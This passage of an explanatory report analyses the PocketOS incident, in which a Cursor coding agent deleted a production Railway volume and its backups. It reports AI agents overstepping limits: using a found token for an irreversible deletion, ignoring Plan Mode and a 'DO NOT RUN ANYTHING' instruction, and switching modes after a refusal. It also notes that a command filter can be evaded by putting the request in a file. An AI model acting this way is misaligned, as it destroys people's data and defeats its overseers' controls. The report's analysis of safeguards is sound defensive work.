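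The code is also relevant to whether one volume ID could have covered two disks at PocketOS. Unlike volumeDelete, the dashboard's function takes an environment ID as well as a volume ID, so it can delete the staging instance of a volume without deleting the production instance. If the two disks shared an ID, a person deleting the staging disk in the dashboard would probably not have affected the production disk.

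### Deletion through the API

Railway carried out delete calls immediately because it honours any authenticated request. Abdelwahab describes the API's contract as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", and writes that automated release scripts rely on it. These scripts run unattended, so requests that waited for a person to respond would break them.

This is a good argument against a prompt, but it is weak against a delay because Railway can report success to a script immediately and still keep the data for two days, as it has done since the incident. The delay can leave customers short of storage, though. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on the free plan had deleted a service and could not install it again because the old volume still counted against their storage limit. A script that creates and deletes volumes all day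 could run into the same problem.

Cooper blamed an old part of the API. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes him as saying that the agent called "a legacy endpoint" without the delay. Customers had more reason to use this endpoint, volumeDelete, than "legacy" suggests, because it was the only method that Railway's API documentation listed for deleting a volume. Railway's own command-line tool used it too.

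Railway's staff also knew that the dashboard and the API handled deletions differently. When antjanlaban deleted the wrong volume on 13 April and asked for help, an employee answered that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The employee pointed out that the API documentation described the deletion as permanent.

Immediate deletion is common elsewhere. According to Akamai's *Delete a volume*, a deletion on its cloud "cannot be undone", and DigitalOcean's *How to Detach and Delete Volumes* has the same warning. The Daily WTF notes that most cloud providers' APIs don't require confirmation either. Some storage systems delay permanent deletion. Software from NetApp, for example, keeps a deleted volume in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default. Railway's old API was therefore fairly ordinary, but customers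 who had used the dashboard could easily have expected the same 48 hours from it.

### Four safeguards against an agent's mistake

Crane and the programmers who discussed his post on Hacker News proposed several safeguards, most of them designed for people or simple scripts. Some of these protect much less against an agent, because it can answer a prompt, read an error message and send a second request.

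#### Confirmation

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane complains that the API had no "type DELETE to confirm" step. One Hacker News commenter asked where in an API anyone would type it. A program can send the word as easily as a person can, and another commenter expected the agent would have answered yes.

Command-line tools have a similar weakness. Railway's tool normally requires confirmation before deleting a volume, but meirelon's commands include a "--yes" option that skips this step. Northflank's *Delete volume* lists a "--force" option that does the same on another hosting platform. These options are meant for scripts, but agents can use them too.

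Confirmation works if it goes through a channel the agent can't reach, such as a text message to the owner's phone. Crane also asked for this. A Hacker News commenter objected that there is little point in offering destructive actions through an API if every one needs a person. A provider could reduce this problem by requiring approval only for volumes the customer has marked as production.

#### Deletion protection

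AWS lets customers switch on deletion protection for some resources, and then refuses to delete those resources until someone sends a separate request to switch the protection off. A Hacker News commenter who described the feature thought AWS had built it for automated tools, which sometimes replace a database when the user expected a small change.

An agent whose token has enough permissions can send both requests. The protection works only if the agent's credentials can't switch it off. AWS customers can restrict credentials this way, but Railway's tokens had no limits on particular operations.

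Even without that restriction, refusing the delete call might have helped PocketOS. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Developers usually protect production databases but not staging ones, so a deletion-protection error would have suggested that the assumption was wrong. Nobody can tell whether the agent would have investigated or just removed the protection.

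#### A dry run with a one-time code

Another Hacker News commenter had built APIs that answer a dangerous request with a dry run, which lists what the request would delete without deleting anything. The response includes a random code that the program must send back to carry out the deletion. The code is valid only for that operation, so if the resources change in the meantime, the program has to start again.

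An agent can copy the code into a second request, but the list gives it information that it would otherwise have to look up. If PocketOS's volume ID covered two disks, a dry run would have shown a production disk next to the staging disk. If the agent had picked the wrong volume, the list would have shown only production. A dry run is therefore more useful than a plain confirmation when an agent is mistaken about what it is deleting, although it can't stop an agent that ignores the list.

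#### Soft delete

Soft delete protects the data even if the agent answers every confirmation prompt and sends every second request, as long as the agent cannot end the waiting period early. On Railway, ending it early appears to be impossible. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer, meirelon, asked Railway to remove a volume immediately, and its support bot replied that the window "cannot be shortened", even by staff. meirelon mistook the delay for a failure and kept repeating the deletion, but the volume stayed in the queue.

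Soft delete would very probably have saved PocketOS's data. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, and he would have had 48 hours to recover the volume. When he published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, up to 18 hours would still have been left. He could have restored the volume himself, without waiting for an answer from Railway.

The window could close before a team that takes weekends off notices the loss, because there are 65 hours between 4 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. PocketOS would still have noticed, because its customers rent out cars on Saturdays.

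### Four kinds of copy

Crane and Railway both write about "backups", but the word covers copies that differ in where they are and who can use them.

| Copy | What it is | Where it is | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A record of a disk at one moment | On the same storage as the disk | Whoever runs the storage |
| Volume backup | A snapshot that Railway takes on the customer's schedule or request | Attached to the volume | The customer, into the same project and environment |
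| Disaster backup | Railway's own copy for emergencies | Offsite, according to Railway | Railway |
| Independent copy | An export that the customer makes | Wherever the customer puts it | The customer, with or without Railway |

Railway's *Backups* describes volume backups as incremental and copy-on-write. To take such a snapshot, the system marks the disk's current contents to be kept but doesn't copy them. When the application changes part of the disk, the system writes the new version elsewhere and keeps the old one for the snapshot. If the application changes 200 megabytes of a 10-gigabyte disk after the snapshot, the snapshot needs only 200 megabytes of extra space, because it shares everything else with the live disk.

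Snapshots of this kind are cheap and quick to make, and they work well for recovering from bad data. If a faulty update corrupts customer records, the developer can restore the previous day's version. But the snapshots give no protection if the shared storage fails or someone destroys it.

Customers can schedule daily, weekly and monthly backups. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. To restore one, Railway creates a new volume from the backup and leaves the previous volume in the project, detached from its service. One Railway page says that any newer backups stay with the previous volume, but *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a separate Railway guide, says that restoring a backup removes the newer ones. A customer with more than one usable backup should therefore be careful about which to restore first.

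### Warnings about volume backups

Railway had told customers from the start that volume backups would not survive a deletion. Its launch post, *Volume Backups*, included a question about how the feature would help someone who deleted the volume, service, project or team. Railway answered, "It doesn't", and added that customers should not delete a volume if they wanted to keep the data.

Railway's documentation page on backups opens by describing a feature that "enables data recovery for all content stored in volumes". The sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" appears at the end, in a list of caveats. Crane quoted it the day after the deletion and fairly called it "buried". The warning about volumeDelete in Railway's API documentation did not mention backups, so someone who read only that page could have expected them to remain.

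Customers had noticed the problem too. In the forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* (tlonny, about 2025), a developer who often wiped test volumes worried about one day wiping production and losing its backups. A helper found no way to prevent this and suggested a template for making offsite backups. Another user advised against keeping a production database on Railway, saying its interface made deletion too easy.

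According to a Hacker News commenter, Google's database service Cloud SQL has an option to keep a database's backups for a set number of days after someone deletes the database.

### Where PocketOS's backups were

Crane writes that Railway stores volume backups "in the same volume" as the data. Abdelwahab instead writes that the API call "performed a cascading delete on the model", which made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. A cascading delete removes a database record and every record that depends on it. The "model" is probably Railway's own record of the volume, so his account suggests that the list of backups disappeared while the backups still existed.

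Crane seems to be right that the backups depended on the same storage as the volume. Railway charges only for backup data that isn't shared with the volume or with other snapshots, so a backup and its volume must have data in common. But The Daily WTF doubted that Railway literally kept backups inside the volume, and it probably doesn't, since a customer's application can't open them as files on its disk.

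In Railway's engineering post, Abdelwahab writes that Railway's machines destroy a volume with the command "zfs destroy -r". ZFS is a storage system with built-in copy-on-write snapshots, and the "-r" option makes the command delete everything that belongs to the volume, including its snapshots. If Railway's volume backups are ZFS snapshots, as its documentation suggests, this command destroys them too.

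Abdelwahab's description of the repair also weakens the claim that the backups only looked unavailable. He writes that Railway has fixed the problem by "additionally delaying the delete on the backups themselves". So the old process deleted the backups, or at least scheduled their deletion. Railway may have stopped the process before it destroyed the data.

Railway recovered PocketOS's data, but this doesn't settle the disagreement because Abdelwahab does not say which copy it used. If Railway used a volume backup, the volume backups still existed and were just no longer visible, but if it used a disaster backup, they may have been deleted.

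### Disaster backups and what support staff told customers

Four days after the deletion, Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps disaster backups offsite "regardless of whether the user configures a backup". The next day, Cooper told ABC News that Railway maintains "both user backups as well as disaster backups", according to Leib.

Railway's support staff, however, had been telling customers that the company did not back up volumes automatically. In *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing (dab15672-ba39-4628-9ee4-9b3258156be3)* (grygoriiperkhun9075, 2026), a customer let a subscription lapse in March, renewed it and found the files on the volume gone. An employee mentioned the 48-hour window and then wrote, "we do not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes". The user antjanlaban asked specifically for a snapshot or backup from Railway's infrastructure. The employee's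 reply did not mention disaster backups, and the thread does not show that the files were recovered.

The answers given to customers who lost data did not change much after the incident. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer who had accidentally replaced a Postgres volume on 7 May asked about infrastructure-level snapshots. The reply was that backups are optional and that customers must set them up for each service. If the customer had wiped the volume instead of deleting it, there was "unfortunately no path forward".

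Railway may not have had disaster backups of these customers' volumes, or its support staff may not have known about them. Most likely, Railway keeps the copies for its own emergencies and does not normally use them to repair a customer's mistake. That fits the purposes Abdelwahab listed, which were hardware failure, natural disaster and data centre failure. It does not fit the employee's flat denial in March, unless "automatic backups" meant only backups that customers can use.

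Railway customers can't rely on a disaster backup because they have no way to see one, check its age or test whether it works. For more than 30 hours, Crane did not know whether such a copy existed. He later got his data back, but antjanlaban apparently did not, and Railway has not explained the difference.

### The 3-2-1 rule

Several Hacker News commenters cited the 3-2-1 rule in response to Crane. A business following it keeps three copies of its data, including the live data, on two kinds of storage, with at least one copy at another site. Using two kinds of storage protects against a fault that affects every device of one type, and the copy at another site protects against fire, theft and similar losses.

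Daily backups of a live Railway volume hardly count as separate copies under the first requirement, however many there are, because they share the volume's storage and disappear with it. Railway's disaster backup may provide the offsite copy, but the customer can't confirm that.

The rule doesn't cover credentials, which mattered at PocketOS. A copy in another city is still at risk if the token that deletes the database can also delete the copy. One Hacker News commenter asked Crane where his "logically decoupled backup" was. A backup is decoupled in this sense if it is under a different account and no credential on the developer's computer can delete it.

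Railway's current guide recommends a logical dump for this purpose, which is a file of the database's structure and contents that the developer can load into Postgres anywhere. Railway writes that only offsite dumps survive if someone deletes a project or volume. The guide includes a short script that makes a dump daily at 03:00 UTC and uploads it to a storage bucket, an online store for files. If PocketOS had used such a script, it could have restored data less than a day old.

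In its guide, Railway describes the result as a copy that survives anything happening to the project, but the example creates the bucket in that same project. Deleting the project could also remove the bucket, and an account token like the one the agent found could probably delete both. Railway also mentions that the bucket can be outside Railway, which is safer.

Two later events gave customers further reasons to keep a copy elsewhere. On 19 May, Google Cloud suspended Railway's account and caused a major outage. Hale (2026) reports in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* that Railway blamed Google for suspending it by mistake. Cooper and colleagues report that attackers in the October breach decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Customers keep passwords and keys in these variables, and the backup script in Railway's guide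 keeps the keys to the bucket there too. A customer can reduce this risk with a key that can add files to the bucket but not delete them.

Railway recommends testing backups with a restore drill, in which the developer loads a dump into an empty test database, compares the number of rows with production and looks at some recent records. The developer should note how long the restore took, which shows how long the business would be down, and how old the dump was, which shows how much work it would lose. A drill would have shown PocketOS that the newest copy it could restore by itself was three months old.

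### Railway's fix

Railway changed volumeDelete within days of the incident. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), dated 1 May, lists the change and gives the PocketOS deletion as the reason. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion made through the API, as it does for the dashboard, and also delays deleting the backups. In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer asked about Crane's post, and a Railway representative confirmed that the company had changed the operation the agent had called.

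The fix covers the exact command that destroyed PocketOS's volume. It does not cover every way to lose the same data.

Wiping is the most important exception. It empties a volume but leaves it in place, while deleting removes the volume itself. Railway gives a customer 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its answer to muckenhammer-create shows that this did not apply to a wipe in May. Railway warns that wiping a volume also deletes all its backups, so one action can destroy the data and the backups without a waiting period. Railway's page of API requests for volumes lists none for wiping, which makes it harder for an agent to wipe a volume by accident.

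An agent with the database password can also delete a table with one command. Soft delete doesn't help in this case because the volume itself isn't deleted. For such cases, Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which customers must switch on in advance. Postgres records each change in a log, and Railway continuously copies this log to a storage bucket, along with a full backup every week and a smaller one every day. The customer can then recreate the database as it was at any moment in roughly the past four weeks, such as one minute before the table was deleted. Railway restores the data to a new database and leaves the original running. In September, Railway extended the feature to MySQL in early access, according to its *Changelog #0308* (2026).

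The backups are also vulnerable because Railway's API has a request that deletes a single backup. Another request locks a backup, but Railway describes the lock only as a way to stop the backup from expiring, so it is unclear whether a lock prevents deliberate deletion.

### Problems with the 48-hour window

When meirelon deleted a volume in August 2026, the command-line tool reported that the volume was deleted, and the API returned "true". Neither mentioned that the deletion could be undone within 48 hours, so a customer who didn't already know this would not know to try. meirelon suggested the wording "queued for deletion". This would also help agents, which may try other ways of removing a volume if they see it still listed after a successful deletion.

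The dashboard didn't show the volume either, because it displays each volume on the card of the service that uses it, and this volume had no service. The only obvious way to cancel the deletion was the link Railway had emailed. In *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), Railway's support bot told a customer who had just deleted a production volume to look for the email, including in the spam folder.

There is little evidence on how well the email works. In *Restore deleted PostgreSQL volume within 48-hour window* (2026), a customer reported in July that no email had come, but Railway's bot found the volume still attached and running, so it may not have been deleted. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, another customer tried to recover a database without the link by attaching the deleted volume to a service. The tool reported success, but the customer could not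 get the data back, which was only development data.

### Later reports involving Railway's own agent

Railway has its own AI agent in the dashboard. Abdelwahab writes that the agent prepares destructive operations as staged changes, which the user must review before they take effect. The agent should not be able to complete this confirmation alone. In May 2026, two customers reported that the agent had replaced their database volumes.

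danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, had asked the agent why a Postgres database had crashed. By the customer's account, the agent suggested that the volume might be corrupted, erased it and created a new one. Railway's support bot examined the customer's screenshots and replied that both changes had the status "Discarded", so Railway had never applied them and the data should still be there. The customer did not reply, and Railway's system later closed the thread. If the bot was right, the agent proposed much the same repair as the one at PocketOS, and the review step kept it from doing any harm.

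The other case followed the outage of 19 May. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, siriuswitje (2026) reported that the agent had replaced a Postgres service's volume, which held 433 megabytes of data, with an empty one. About a week later, a Railway representative confirmed that the data were still on the original volume and blamed the outage for corrupting the database's log. The representative advised making a backup before trying a repair. siriuswitje answered that the Hobby plan did not allow backups, although Railway's bot had told danniel-porto that it did. The repair command also failed, because it had to run as a different user. The thread ends there, marked "Awaiting Railway Response".

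## The outage and the recovery of the data

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane writes that three months of reservations had disappeared, along with the accounts of new customers. He spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings by hand, and says every one of them was doing emergency work. He doesn't say how many firms were affected, or how many bookings or rentals they lost. Leib and Live Science rely on him for this part and don't quote a rental firm, so the scale of the harm is unknown.

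### Working from a three-month-old copy

PocketOS got its software running again by restoring the newest backup it could find, which was three months old. Crane does not say where the company had kept this copy, but it was presumably stored outside the deleted volume, because the volume's own backups had become unavailable.

Each firm's records in this copy stopped in late January, so they would have included an April booking made in December but not one made in February. Many people book a rental car only days or weeks ahead, so most of that Saturday's pickups were probably missing. If the firms' booking websites used the same copy, they may also have offered cars that someone had already reserved.

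Some of the missing information still existed at other companies. PocketOS's product page on SourceForge, a software directory, describes automated charges, refunds and deposit holds, and calendars that sync with Turo. Crane worked from payment histories at Stripe, which processes card payments, and from linked calendars and confirmation emails. None of these was a full booking record, so someone had to match them for each reservation. A payment shows who paid, how much and when. A calendar may show the days a car was taken, and a confirmation email normally gives the renter's name, the car and the pickup time.

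Other records may have been harder to replace. According to the same product page, PocketOS also handles renter verification, insurance checks, rental agreements and car check-in. A clerk who had worked out that a customer had a booking might still not have known whether the customer had signed an agreement or passed an insurance check. Crane doesn't mention these records.

### A customer in Stripe but not in the database

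Rental firms that had subscribed to PocketOS after the January copy was made had no account in the restored database. They presumably couldn't log in, but Stripe went on charging their cards because it held their subscriptions, which the deletion hadn't affected.

Asking the firm to sign up again could have created a second subscription. To avoid this, PocketOS would have had to recreate the account and link it to the existing subscription in Stripe. A firm that had cancelled in February could also have reappeared in the database as a customer, with no active subscription in Stripe.

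Before the recovery, Crane wrote that he expected this work to take weeks. Most of it was probably no longer necessary afterward, because the recovered database should have contained the March account and its link to Stripe.

### Railway's response

Cooper's first reply to Crane on X was "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves, and Abdelwahab writes that Railway continuously runs them on the AI agent in its dashboard. Cooper may have assumed at first that this agent had deleted the volume. The request came from Cursor, so tests of Railway's agent would not have prevented it.

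Crane quotes this reply but later in the same post writes that Cooper, Railway's chief executive, "has not personally responded to this incident publicly". Taken literally, that is wrong, since Cooper's reply was public. Crane probably meant that Cooper had not followed up. At the end of the post, Crane complains that he should have had a personal call.

Crane also suggested two reasons why Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the data. Either Railway knew that it couldn't and was deciding how to tell him, or it had no recovery method and was trying to put one together. Railway recovered the data the next day, so the first explanation was wrong, and the speed of the recovery makes the second doubtful.

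On Sunday, Crane announced that Cooper had sent him a direct message with the news. Tom's Hardware shows a Monday date for the post, which would mean he posted it after 5 p.m. in Utah if the date is in British time. Both men later told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch.

In that interview, Leib quotes Crane saying that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out". But Crane's post on Saturday already quoted Cooper's reply, so Cooper knew about the deletion by then. Perhaps he didn't realise that the data were still missing, or assumed that his staff were dealing with it.

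If the restoration really took half an hour, PocketOS spent almost all of the two days waiting for someone at Railway to start it. Cooper told Latent Space that Railway had 35 employees and three million users, and that it preferred building systems to adding staff. That may work for routine questions, but an unusual recovery on a weekend needed someone with the knowledge and authority to attempt it. Railway has not explained the delay, so a shortage of staff is only one possible cause.

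### How long the outage lasted

Many reports give the length of the outage as 30 hours. The number comes from Crane's post, which he called a "30-hour timeline". It is the time between the deletion and the post's publication. By then PocketOS was running on the old copy, and Crane wrote that customers were "operational, with significant data gaps". Railway had not yet recovered the missing data.

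| Situation | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No production database | Friday afternoon | When PocketOS loaded the old copy, before Crane's post on Saturday | Unknown, but at most about 30 hours |
| Working service with about three months of records missing | When PocketOS loaded the old copy | Railway's recovery on Sunday | Unknown, but probably a day or more |
| Wait for the missing data | Friday afternoon | Railway's recovery on Sunday | About two days |

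Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a "30-hour outage", but also says that PocketOS used the old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Leib writes that the agent threw the business into chaos for 30 hours. Thirty hours is too short for the whole period PocketOS worked without the missing records, and may be too long for the time its software was down.

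### How complete the recovery was

Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware describes the data as restored "apparently in full". PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that Railway recovered "a more recent backup". These accounts may differ in meaning, because a backup lacks any changes made after it. PocketOS would have lost nothing if Railway recovered the disk as it was just before the deletion, but a copy from Friday morning would lack the bookings made between then and the deletion.

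In a later thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, someone answering a customer wrote that Railway had safeguards for events like the PocketOS deletion, "a snapshot, in this case". This may be a clue to how the data was recovered, but it is unclear whether the person worked for Railway, and they didn't give the snapshot's age. Railway's blog post does not credit disaster backups with saving PocketOS's data, although the customer believed it did.

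The recovery was probably complete or close to it. Crane had complained loudly about Railway on Saturday and had a large audience for any further complaint. He then announced that Railway had "recovered the data", and two days later he told ABC News that it was restored. He mentioned no missing data in either statement. However, he did not explicitly confirm that every record had returned, so the claim of a full recovery comes only from Railway.

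Even a perfect copy of Friday's database would have lacked the bookings and payments that firms recorded over the weekend. Those were in the old copy PocketOS had put into service, or in any notes the firms had made. PocketOS would have had to add them to the recovered database and check for conflicts, such as two reservations for the same car. Neither company has described this work.

### Reports of a permanent loss

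Some early reports that describe the data as gone are still online. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the incident had "wiped out months of consumer data". The site later published another article about the recovery. Live Science updated its original article with Railway's confirmation that it had restored the data.

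The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is also misleading. It lists "significant data loss" among the effects, although it is dated 27 April, the day after the recovery. It also repeats the 30-hour figure for the outage. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns that it is not the organisation's official view. A count of permanent data losses based on the entry should exclude PocketOS.

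### Whether other customers could expect the same help

Railway often refuses to restore data that a customer has deleted. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, shkumbin asked about a project deleted months earlier, and Railway's support bot answered that the company did not offer restoration "for user-initiated actions like this". The case is a weak comparison with PocketOS because there may have been nothing left to restore after so long.

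The customer in *ACCIDENTAL CLI DELETION* asked for help while the service was still down. They had deleted a project with Railway's command-line tool and wrote that they were losing customers every minute. They were told that the deletion was permanent and that Railway could not restore the project or its databases.

The customer who asked for the same help as PocketOS ran a business that teaches science to children in Atlantic Canada. They had accidentally used a database command that deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. The reply called this a "very different" scenario because PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's API. The distinction has a technical basis, since Railway's systems record the deletion of a volume, but table deletions appear in them as ordinary changes to the files on a disk.

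That distinction does not explain why antjanlaban, who had used the same volumeDelete command, apparently got nothing back. Railway may have had no usable copy of that data. Publicity may also have mattered, since millions of people saw Crane's post and it led to direct contact with the chief executive. Railway has not said how it decides when to attempt such a recovery, so a customer with a smaller audience can't count on one.

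### PocketOS after the recovery

On Saturday Crane wrote that he was "appalled" by Railway's response, told readers they might want to reconsider using it and said that he had contacted lawyers. But on Sunday he wrote that he had "always LOVED" Railway's tools and wanted to help improve them. Cooper told ABC News that Railway was working with Crane on improvements, and that all of those discussed so far were already in development before the deletion.

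PocketOS therefore seems to have stayed with Railway at first, although neither company has publicly confirmed a long-term arrangement. Coverage from those days reports no lawsuit or lost customers. Crane's offer to work with Railway makes a lawsuit against it less likely, but he did not withdraw his statement about lawyers or make Cursor a similar offer. PC Gamer describes PocketOS as back to normal.

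In replies on X quoted by PC Gamer, Crane admitted one mistake, "having a production key on our computer". He wrote that PocketOS had "owned it with our customers all weekend" and that he had been up for two days straight helping them. According to a copy made by a reader of Crane's post, a notice on PocketOS's website gave customers a different explanation, "an infrastructure incident at one of our service providers", and promised an update by 10 a.m. Pacific time. Crane may have been more open with customers when he spoke to them directly.

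He did not give up AI agents. He told ABC News that he would "absolutely use it every day", although he worried that existing tools were built on the assumption that a person was supervising them. Neither that interview nor the replies quoted by PC Gamer mention a change in how PocketOS stores its tokens or backs up its data.

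## Why written rules and Plan Mode did not stop the deletion

PocketOS had given its coding agent written rules, and Crane later wrote that Cursor was in Plan Mode when the agent deleted the volume. The rules could influence the model but could not block a command. Plan Mode also relied largely on instructions and left the terminal available. Cursor had other controls that could have stopped the request, but neither Cursor nor PocketOS has published how those controls were set.

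### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction in a language model's input makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. With an enforced limit, other software checks the model's output and blocks certain actions. If Cursor blocked every command containing the word volumeDelete, the model could write such a command repeatedly without deleting anything.

Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* lists approval prompts, sandboxing and hooks (small programs that can reject an action) as security controls. It lists written rules under "steering" and warns that they are "suggestions, not guarantees". This warning was online by 10 May 2026, about two weeks after the deletion, and may have been there earlier. The day after the deletion, Crane had likewise written that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

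Even a very effective instruction will sometimes fail if enough people rely on it. Suppose a rule cuts the chance of a destructive command to 1 in 100,000 per session (an invented figure). A developer who runs 1,000 sessions a year would have about a 1% chance of seeing such a command that year, and would reasonably think the rule works. But 100,000 such developers would have about 1,000 incidents a year.

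### How Cursor assembles the model's input

Along with the conversation and the results of its tools, the model receives three kinds of written instructions at each step:

- **System prompt:** Cursor's own standing instructions.
- **Rules:** instructions that a user, a project or a team has written. Cursor adds the ones that apply before every request.
- **Mode instructions:** in Plan Mode, a reminder not to change anything yet.

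PocketOS's rules were therefore probably in the model's input when it wrote the delete command, along with the credential error and the contents of the file that held the token. The model receives all of this as text, and writing a rule in capital letters does not make it able to block a command.

The instructions can also conflict. In April 2026, a user running Claude Opus 4.6 posted *I can't believe this bug is back again* on Cursor's forum and quoted some of the text the model had received. One instruction prohibited changes in Plan Mode, while another was to "Be proactive about switching to the optimal mode". The user thought the second instruction might have encouraged the model to leave Plan Mode without permission.

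### The two quoted rules

The agent's written explanation quotes two rules. The first, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", presumably came from PocketOS, since Cursor is unlikely to put swearing in its system prompt. The agent attributed the second to its "system rules". Crane writes that these are consistent with both Cursor's documented system prompt and PocketOS's project rules, so it is unclear which company wrote the second rule.

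To follow the rule against guessing, the model has to recognise that it is guessing. The agent wrongly assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. That is plausible for a service that keeps its environments separate, and a model can state a false assumption in the same words as a fact. The rule gives no test for telling the two apart. A coding agent also has to infer things constantly, such as what an error means or which file contains a function. If it took the rule literally, it could do very little, so it has to judge which guesses matter.

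The second rule prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program that records the history of a project's code. The rule's two examples are a forced push, which can overwrite the shared copy of that history, and a hard reset, which discards unsaved work. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, not a git command, so the rule covers the deletion only by analogy.

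A careful person told to ask before overwriting code would probably realize that they should also ask before deleting a database. A model may make the same inference, but the rule's wording does not require it. Because the rule names one program, it could even suggest that its author was worried only about code.

Several accounts describe the rule as broader than it was. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) says that the agent ignored instructions against destructive or irreversible commands, but does not mention git. Near the end of his post, Crane also refers to Cursor's "don't run destructive operations" rule. A general ban would have covered the deletion, but the only wording Crane quotes from the rule is about git.

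### Whether a better rule would have been enough

A better rule would describe actions that are easy to recognise. For this case, PocketOS could have written:

- If a credential fails, stop and report the error.
- Use only credentials that the user has supplied for this task.
- Do not delete or replace a database, volume or service by any method unless the user has named it and asked for its deletion.

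The first two rules apply before the agent has a working token, so the model would have had to ignore several clear instructions in a row to delete the volume. These rules would probably have made the deletion much less likely.

There is good reason to doubt they would have been enough. Under Plan Mode's instruction, as the April forum user quotes it, the model must not "run any non-readonly tools" or "otherwise make any changes to the system". That covers a volume deletion without any analogy to git. If Crane is right about Plan Mode, the model had very probably received this instruction and sent the request anyway.

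An even plainer instruction failed in December 2025. *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* (2025) describes a Cursor user who told an agent running Claude Opus 4.5, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". According to the incident report in the thread, the agent acknowledged the instruction, then immediately ran commands that stopped some processes and tried to start others.

Cursor's staff have repeatedly linked such failures to long conversations. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, about a February 2026 version, a staff member wrote that the model is more likely to stop following the Plan Mode constraint in a long thread. In *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, staff said that with Opus 4.6 the constraint is more reliable at the start of a new session. A user in *Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode* had the problem after carrying out one plan and returning to Plan Mode in the same chat, which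 the reply attributed to the "large prior context".

One likely reason is that the instruction becomes a smaller part of the input as the agent adds files, errors and command output. But the staff's comments come from support work and include no failure rates. The user in the February thread also reported that the suggested workarounds, including starting a new chat, had not helped. The length of PocketOS's session is unknown.

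In another version of the problem, the agent carried on after a Plan Mode prompt timed out, and a staff member suggested adding one more written rule. The example in *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing* begins with "CRITICAL" and tells the model never to edit files or run commands in Plan Mode. The staff member called it "not perfect" but said it made the problem less frequent, which is about as much as a written rule can achieve.

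A hook can turn part of a rule into an enforced limit. Cursor's example is a short script that reads each terminal command before it runs and rejects those that use git. PocketOS could have adapted it like this:

```
if the command contains "volumeDelete":
    reject the command
    tell the agent that a person must delete volumes
```

This would have stopped the published command whatever the model had concluded about staging. It would not stop every deletion, because an agent could put the request in a file and run a command that contains the file's name instead of the request. PocketOS's agent probably had no reason to disguise the request, though, since by its own account it believed the deletion was safe. A bigger problem is that someone at PocketOS would have had to think of volumeDelete in advance, and Crane did not know his token could be used for it.

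### What Plan Mode enforced

Cursor's *Plan Mode* page describes how the agent asks questions, studies the code and then writes a plan, which the user reviews before clicking to build it. The page does not mention any block on terminal commands before that click. Smith's post announcing the feature, also titled *Plan Mode*, describes new tools for creating and updating plans.

Crane writes that Cursor marketed Plan Mode as read-only until the user gave approval. Cursor's staff also referred to its "read-only constraint" on the forum, but they had explained that it was not a technical block. In *Plan mode*, a thread about a version from January 2026, a user complained that Cursor kept switching to Agent mode, in which it carries out changes. A staff member replied that Plan Mode "has all tools enabled" and that the line between planning and doing depended on how the model interpreted the user's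 messages, "not strict logic". No setting could prevent the switch.

The same reply recommended Ask mode for questions, because that mode gives the model only search tools. According to Cursor's release notes, the company also put Ask mode in a read-only sandbox that applies even when the user has allowed every command to run. Cursor could therefore enforce a read-only mode but had not done so for Plan Mode.

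Google chose a stricter design for Gemini CLI, its coding agent for the terminal. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) announced in March that the tool's plan mode restricts the agent to a subset of its tools. A Cursor user who had read about it could easily have expected Cursor's Plan Mode to work the same way.

PocketOS's agent could have sent the request while still in Plan Mode, since the terminal was available there. It could also have switched to Agent mode first. That switch was supposed to require the user's consent, but the April forum user reported that Cursor had changed modes even after they refused. The model received a tool message that the user had rejected the switch, then a system message that it was now in Agent mode. The user stopped the agent before it changed any files. Cursor's staff wrote that they were already tracking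 this kind of bug and had received several similar reports in the previous weeks.

That version of Cursor dates from 9 April, so PocketOS may well have been using it or a similar one two weeks later. But Crane has not reported a change of mode, and no published screenshot or log supports his statement that Cursor was in Plan Mode.

### How the command could have run

Since all tools were enabled in Plan Mode, the main technical barrier was the setting that controls terminal commands. The best evidence of how it worked in April is Cursor's documentation as it stood on 10 May. *Terminal* lists three modes. "Ask Every Time" requires the user to approve each command, "Run Everything" requires no approval, and "Run in Sandbox" runs commands automatically but restricts what they can write to and which internet addresses they can contact.

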